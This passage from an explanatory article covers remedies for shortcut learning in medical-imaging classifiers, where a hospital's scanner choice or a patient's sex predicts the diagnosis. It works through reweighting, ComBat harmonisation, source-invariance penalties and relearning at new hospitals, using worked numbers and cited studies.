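The most reliable remedy is to break the link between scanner and cancer before training a model. If hospital A assigned patients to scanners at random, as hospital B does, the choice of scanner would not help predict cancer. But then only about 18 of every 100 patients with cancer would get the advanced scanner, instead of 90. If that scanner really does show tumours better, a hospital could hardly justify random assignment for the sake of a training set.

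Collecting more data at hospital A is slow. Its standard scanner images ten patients with cancer per 1,000 scans, so the hospital would have to scan 9,000 patients to collect 90. Adding 1,000 patients from hospital B is quicker, but it lowers the scanner's likelihood ratio only from 9 to 3.9, because hospital A's routing still affects the data. The developer would also have to include hospital B's healthy patients as well as those with cancer. Otherwise, the hospital a scan came from would predict the label, as in the COVID-19 datasets.

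Improving the composition of training data can help a great deal, even without adding more. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to detect heart failure or pneumonia on X-rays where the diagnosis coincided exactly with an attribute such as the patient's sex. They compared these with networks trained on a similar number of X-rays without that link, and tested both on patients for whom the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. For sex, breaking the link raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.81 in their own hospital's data, and from 0.53 to 0.78 and 0.63 to 0.82 in two public collections. However, a perfect link is an extreme case, and these results are for sex rather than scanner identity.

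### Deleting fields and parts of the image

Deleting the shortcut is the easiest remedy, but deleting a header field leaves the scanner's traces in the pixels. In one mammography dataset, texture still predicted the label after Toufah and colleagues had resized every image. Deletion works better when the cue is confined to one part of the image. For example, cropping the surgical ink out of the mole photographs cut the false alarms from 58 to 3.

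Deletion can also create a leak. In the 2008 pneumonia competition run by the operations-research society INFORMS, the organisers deleted the pneumonia codes, which left some records with no codes at all. Some records were only for accounting, but a separate field marked the ones that concerned a medical condition. In the test data, every record with that mark and no codes was a pneumonia case.

Rosset and colleagues show how easily a model could find this pattern. When they gave logistic regression the number of codes as an ordinary number, the model could only raise or lower the risk steadily with each extra code, and its AUC was 0.80. Entering the same number as a category let the model give records with no codes their own weight, and the AUC rose to 0.88. They argue that such a large gain from such a small change should have made a modeller suspicious, particularly because it implied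 that the risk of pneumonia didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of diagnoses.

The no-time-machine rule is a safer guide to what to delete, but it requires a date for every record and diagnosis, and the competition data had no precise time stamps. Applying the rule also removes harmless information along with the leak.

### Matching and reweighting

A developer who can't change the data can still give patients different weights in training. The simplest way is matching, which balances the training data the same way as the balanced test set. The scanner then no longer predicts cancer, but at hospital A matching discards 800 of the 1,000 scans. Half the remaining patients have cancer, so a model trained on them would give a patient with the shadow an 80% chance of cancer instead of 31%. The developer has to divide the predicted odds by 9 to correct this.

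Reweighting keeps every patient. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use a formula that, for hospital A, becomes

weight = share with this diagnosis × share on this scanner / share with both

The numerator is how common the combination would be if scanner and diagnosis were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

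| Patients at hospital A | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, advanced scanner | 90 | 0.10 × 0.18 / 0.09 = 0.2 | 18 |
| Cancer, standard scanner | 10 | 0.10 × 0.82 / 0.01 = 8.2 | 82 |
| No cancer, advanced scanner | 90 | 0.90 × 0.18 / 0.09 = 1.8 | 162 |
| No cancer, standard scanner | 810 | 0.90 × 0.82 / 0.81 = 0.91 | 738 |

During training, the model's error on each patient is multiplied by that patient's weight. The weighted numbers match hospital B's average numbers under random assignment, so the scanner's likelihood ratio is 1 and identifying the scanner does not help the model.

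The drawback is that ten patients now carry 82% of the total weight given to cancer cases. Each counts as much as 41 cancer patients from the advanced scanner, so if one has an unusual tumour or a wrong label, that single case may strongly affect what the model learns.

The effective sample size measures this loss. If n independent measurements each have variance σ², their ordinary average has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each patient's weight and Σ means the sum over patients. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

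effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the patients with cancer, this is

100² / (90 × 0.2² + 10 × 8.2²) = 10,000 / 676 = 14.8

So the 100 cancer patients give an average about as precise as one from 15 equally weighted patients. If the developer estimates the share of cancers that show the shadow, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points. Averages for the patients without cancer lose little precision, since their effective sample size falls only from 900 to 840.

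The developer could instead leave the cancer patients' weights at 1 and reweight only the others, so that 90% of their weight also falls on the advanced scanner. All 100 cancer patients then count fully, and the effective number of patients without cancer falls to about 111. This seems better when cancers are the scarce cases. However, the weighted data now resemble those of a hospital that does 90% of its scans on the advanced machine. What the model learns about tumours on the standard machine also still depends on ten patients, whatever weights the developer chooses.

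Both matching and reweighting need some patients in every combination of scanner and diagnosis, a condition Makar and colleagues call overlap. If hospital A had scanned no cancer patients on the standard machine, the reweighting formula would divide by zero. Jabbour and colleagues say resampling is unlikely to work well across many hospitals, especially when the prevalence is unknown or there is little data. They also note that a team may have a trained model without its training data.

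### Harmonising the scanners

Harmonisation changes the measurements instead of reweighting the patients. ComBat, a widely used method that comes from gene-expression research, estimates how far each source shifts and stretches the values of each feature, then reverses both effects. This assumes that differences between scanners can be separated from differences between their patients.

This is hard at hospital A. Suppose a feature averages 1 in patients with cancer and 0 in the others, and the scanner has no effect on it. Because of how patients are routed, the feature still averages 0.5 on the advanced scanner and 0.012 on the standard one. Software that treats this difference as a scanner effect and subtracts each scanner's average will shrink the gap between patients with and without cancer from 1 to 0.61, removing about two-fifths of a real sign of cancer.

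The usual protection is to give the software each patient's diagnosis so that it preserves differences due to the disease. But this can write the label into the data. Suppose the software estimates that values from one scanner are twice as spread out as they should be, and moves each patient's value halfway towards the average for their diagnosis, which is 0 for patients without cancer and 1 for patients with it. If two patients on that scanner both have a raw value of 0.4, the one without cancer moves to 0.2 and the one with cancer moves to 0.7. A model can now separate them even though their measurements were identical. A new patient has no diagnosis yet, so the software couldn't process her scan in the same way.

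Errors in normalisation can be serious, as a dispute in cancer genomics shows. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbial DNA in tumours and blood could distinguish types of cancer. In 2023, Gihawi and colleagues found that the paper's normalisation had given each tumour type an artificial signature, even for microbes with no detected DNA. They also found that most of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human. Poore's group replied that the raw data predicted cancer type about as well when they analysed each batch separately. That reply addresses whether a signal exists, but doesn't make the artificial signatures harmless. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

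#### ComBat on pathology foundation models

Recent results on tumour slides give little reason to rely on ComBat. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested it on six pathology foundation models and four skin, breast and lung cancer tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. They varied how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data while keeping the number of slides fixed. The hospital never predicted the diagnosis in the test slides, so a model that relied on it would lose accuracy.

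They measured the link between hospital and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. For scanner and cancer at hospital A, V is 0.62. Their summary score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, so a model that always guessed would score 50 and a perfect one 100.

Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. ComBat lowered the summary score in 34 of the 48 combinations of foundation model, task and method for combining a slide's patches, and the average change was a loss of 0.63 points. The effect depended heavily on the dataset, and a developer couldn't know in advance whether ComBat would help or hurt. It helped in nine of twelve combinations on CAMELYON16, by up to 7.8 points, and hurt in eleven of twelve on a breast-cancer set from TCGA, by up to 8.5 points.

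The choice of foundation model mattered much more. Without ComBat, the average score ranged from 65.3 to 85.0 across models. Part of this range reflects general ability, because the score mixes accuracy with robustness. But the two best models, CONCH and KEEP, also had the embeddings least dominated by the hospital. Both learned from text as well as images, though two models are too few to show that the text was responsible.

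These tests were partly unfair to ComBat, because at a V of 1 hospital and diagnosis are perfectly linked, as in some of the COVID-19 datasets, and no correction can separate them. Tests with more hospitals might also turn out differently. But ComBat has not done much better when combined with other methods. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with ComBat or a similar batch correction, but this did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals. They also found that foundation models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), although these models differ in other ways too.

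### Training the model to ignore the source

Instead of correcting the inputs, a developer can penalise the model during training whenever its internal features reveal the source. This requires a record of each training scan's source, which Makar and colleagues call an auxiliary label. The model doesn't need that record once it is in use. Their method minimises

weighted prediction error + α × (difference between the sources)²

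The second term measures how much the distribution of the model's internal features differs between the two sources, and α sets the term's weight. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, uses the function of the features whose average differs most between the sources. It is zero only if the distributions are identical.

This method uses the weights from the reweighting table, and without them the penalty can make the model worse. At hospital A, 37.5% of patients on the advanced scanner have the shadow, compared with 15.5% on the standard one, only because more of the advanced scanner's patients have cancer. A penalty on unweighted data would therefore push the model to ignore the shadow. After weighting, the share is 19.5% on both scanners, so the model can use the shadow without penalty.

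Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut instead of the scanner. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. One test set had the same link between sex and pneumonia, and in the other, half of each sex had pneumonia.

| Training method | AUC, link present | AUC, link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
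| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method did best once the link was gone, and it seemed to lose no performance while the link was present. The second result is doubtful because the standard network is a weak basis for comparison. By the stated proportions, a rule that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.86 when the link is present, and networks can recognise sex from these X-rays almost perfectly. The standard network scored only 0.71, so it made poor use of the shortcut.

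The combined method probably didn't remove the shortcut completely either. A network that ignored sex should score about the same on both test sets, but this one's score fell from 0.85 to 0.75. With the penalty but without weights, the score fell by only 0.05, but the network was less accurate.

The developer also has to know which shortcut to penalise. Makar and colleagues acknowledge this and say maps of the image regions a model relies on may suggest candidates, although these are poor at revealing a scanner's grain. Their method handles two sources. With more sources, it would need a penalty for every pair, which is 9,730 penalties for 140 institutions. They suggest a different measure of dependence for such cases.

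#### Borrowing features from another diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues' method works without recording or even identifying the source. They first train the whole network on a related diagnosis whose data don't have the unwanted link. They then freeze every layer except the last, which has about a thousand weights, and train that layer on the target diagnosis. The idea is that a network that never learned to detect the shortcut will give the last layer little to use except signs of disease.

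They tested this on patients with acute respiratory failure, using pneumonia as the related diagnosis and heart failure as the target. In the heart-failure training data, diagnosis was linked to whether the patient was over 63. On test patients without that link, standard training gave an AUC of 0.66 and their method gave 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, and the confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92) overlap slightly, but a paired comparison on the same patients also favoured their method.

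Some of the improvement may have come from extra data. The new method also learned from two large public X-ray collections, while the standard network started from everyday photographs. The pneumonia step does appear to have helped, because versions that used the public collections without it did worse than the full method.

A model built on a frozen network can still rely on a shortcut, because its last layer can use any cue that the frozen features contain. Carretero and colleagues froze all their foundation models, and accuracy still fell as the hospital became more predictive. In the Newfoundland mammography study, a single layer on a frozen encoder could identify the source dataset almost perfectly. Jabbour and colleagues' approach requires a related diagnosis for which the cue was of little use. That might be difficult to find at hospital A, since doctors who send suspected cancers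 to the better scanner may well send other serious cases there too.

### Relearning the cue at each hospital

All these methods try to stop the model from using the scanner, which gives up real information about hospital A's patients. The alternative is to keep the cue and relearn at each hospital how it relates to the diagnosis. If the new hospital has confirmed diagnoses, the developer can retrain the last layer on them. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to adapt without diagnoses from the new hospital, using the features whose relationship to the diagnosis stays the same.

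Suppose hospital E is hospital A in reverse. Its standard scanner is closer to the wards, so its doctors use that one for the patients they worry about. The standard scanner gets 90 patients with cancer and 90 without, and the advanced one gets 10 with cancer and 810 without. Hospital A's model would have an AUC of 0.14 at hospital E, far worse than guessing, because it would treat the advanced scanner as a sign of cancer.

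At both hospitals, a patient with the shadow has a 30.8% chance of cancer and a patient without it has a 5.0% chance. Hospital E's developer assigns each patient the matching estimate and averages the estimates for each scanner. These averages understate the difference between the scanners because the shadow is an imperfect sign of cancer, but the developer can correct for this. The average estimate is 20.45% for patients with cancer and 8.84% for patients without it, which the developer can calculate from the two chances and how common the shadow is at hospital E. The closer a scanner's average is to 20.45%, the larger the share of its patients who have cancer.

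estimated prevalence = (scanner's average − 8.84%) / (20.45% − 8.84%)

| Hospital E | Standard scanner | Advanced scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the shadow | 37.5% | 15.5% |
| Average estimate from the shadow | 14.64% | 8.98% |
| Estimated prevalence | 50% | 1.2% |

The last row matches the true prevalence on each scanner, even though the developer hasn't seen any diagnoses. Using Bayes' rule to combine the relearned ratios with the shadow raises the AUC at hospital E to 0.94, from 0.73 for the shadow alone.

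#### When relearning fails

Eastwood and colleagues prove that this works with enough patients, under certain conditions. The chance of cancer given the stable feature must be the same at every hospital, and the model's estimates of that chance must be accurate. The stable feature must be informative, even if only weakly. The two cues must also be independent given the diagnosis, the same condition that justifies multiplying their likelihood ratios.

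The first of these conditions can fail just because cancer is more common at one hospital than at another. If 20% of a hospital's patients had cancer instead of 10%, the shadow would mean a 50% chance of cancer instead of 31%, even if the shadow looked the same on every scan. Prevalence often differs between hospitals, so a developer would first have to adjust for it.

The method can fail badly when the cues are not independent given the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital sends exactly the patients with a shadow to its advanced scanner, perhaps because an earlier X-ray showed it. The average estimate on that scanner is then 30.8%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 189%. The method caps this at 100%, so it would treat every patient scanned there as certain to have cancer, when fewer than a third do. Eastwood and colleagues add a penalty during training to find features that are independent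 given the diagnosis, but the penalty can enforce independence only at the hospitals in the training data.

The method also needs more data when the stable feature is weak. With hospital E's 1,000 patients, the estimated prevalence on the advanced scanner has a standard error of roughly 2.8 percentage points, more than twice the estimate. About a third of the time, the estimate would fall below zero, and the method would round it up to zero and rule out cancer for everyone on that scanner, including the ten who have it. A hospital would need to set a minimum prevalence above zero to prevent this.

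#### Results on digits and tumour slides

The method's best result is on an artificial task in which Eastwood and colleagues used coloured images of handwritten digits. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time, while colour predicts the label better than shape in training but is misleading in the test. A standard network was right on 27.9% of the test images. Their network scored 70.6% when it used only the stable features and 88.1% after relearning how colour related to the label. A network trained on the correct test labels scored 89.9%. The method also did well on a simulated dataset that violated the independence condition, so mild violations may not matter much.

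Relearning made almost no difference on Camelyon17, a dataset of real tumour slides from five hospitals. The standard network scored 90.2%, while Eastwood and colleagues' network scored 89.8% before relearning and 90.3% after. They explain that their method can help only where avoiding unstable cues helps, and here a network designed to avoid such cues did no better than the standard one.

Earlier work had reported only about 70% for the standard network on the same slides. Eastwood and colleagues gained another 20 points by lowering the learning rate and stopping training sooner. A team whose model fails at a new hospital should therefore check the training settings before trying a more elaborate remedy.

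Relearning could still be useful for monitoring. If hospital A's advanced scanner broke down and everyone went to the standard one, the estimated prevalence on that machine would rise from about 1% to about 10% as the new scans came in. The hospital would then know, without waiting months for confirmed diagnoses, that the scanner used no longer indicated a patient's risk as it had before. But the doctor who booked the scan would learn nothing new from even a perfectly relearned cue, because it reflects her own suspicion.
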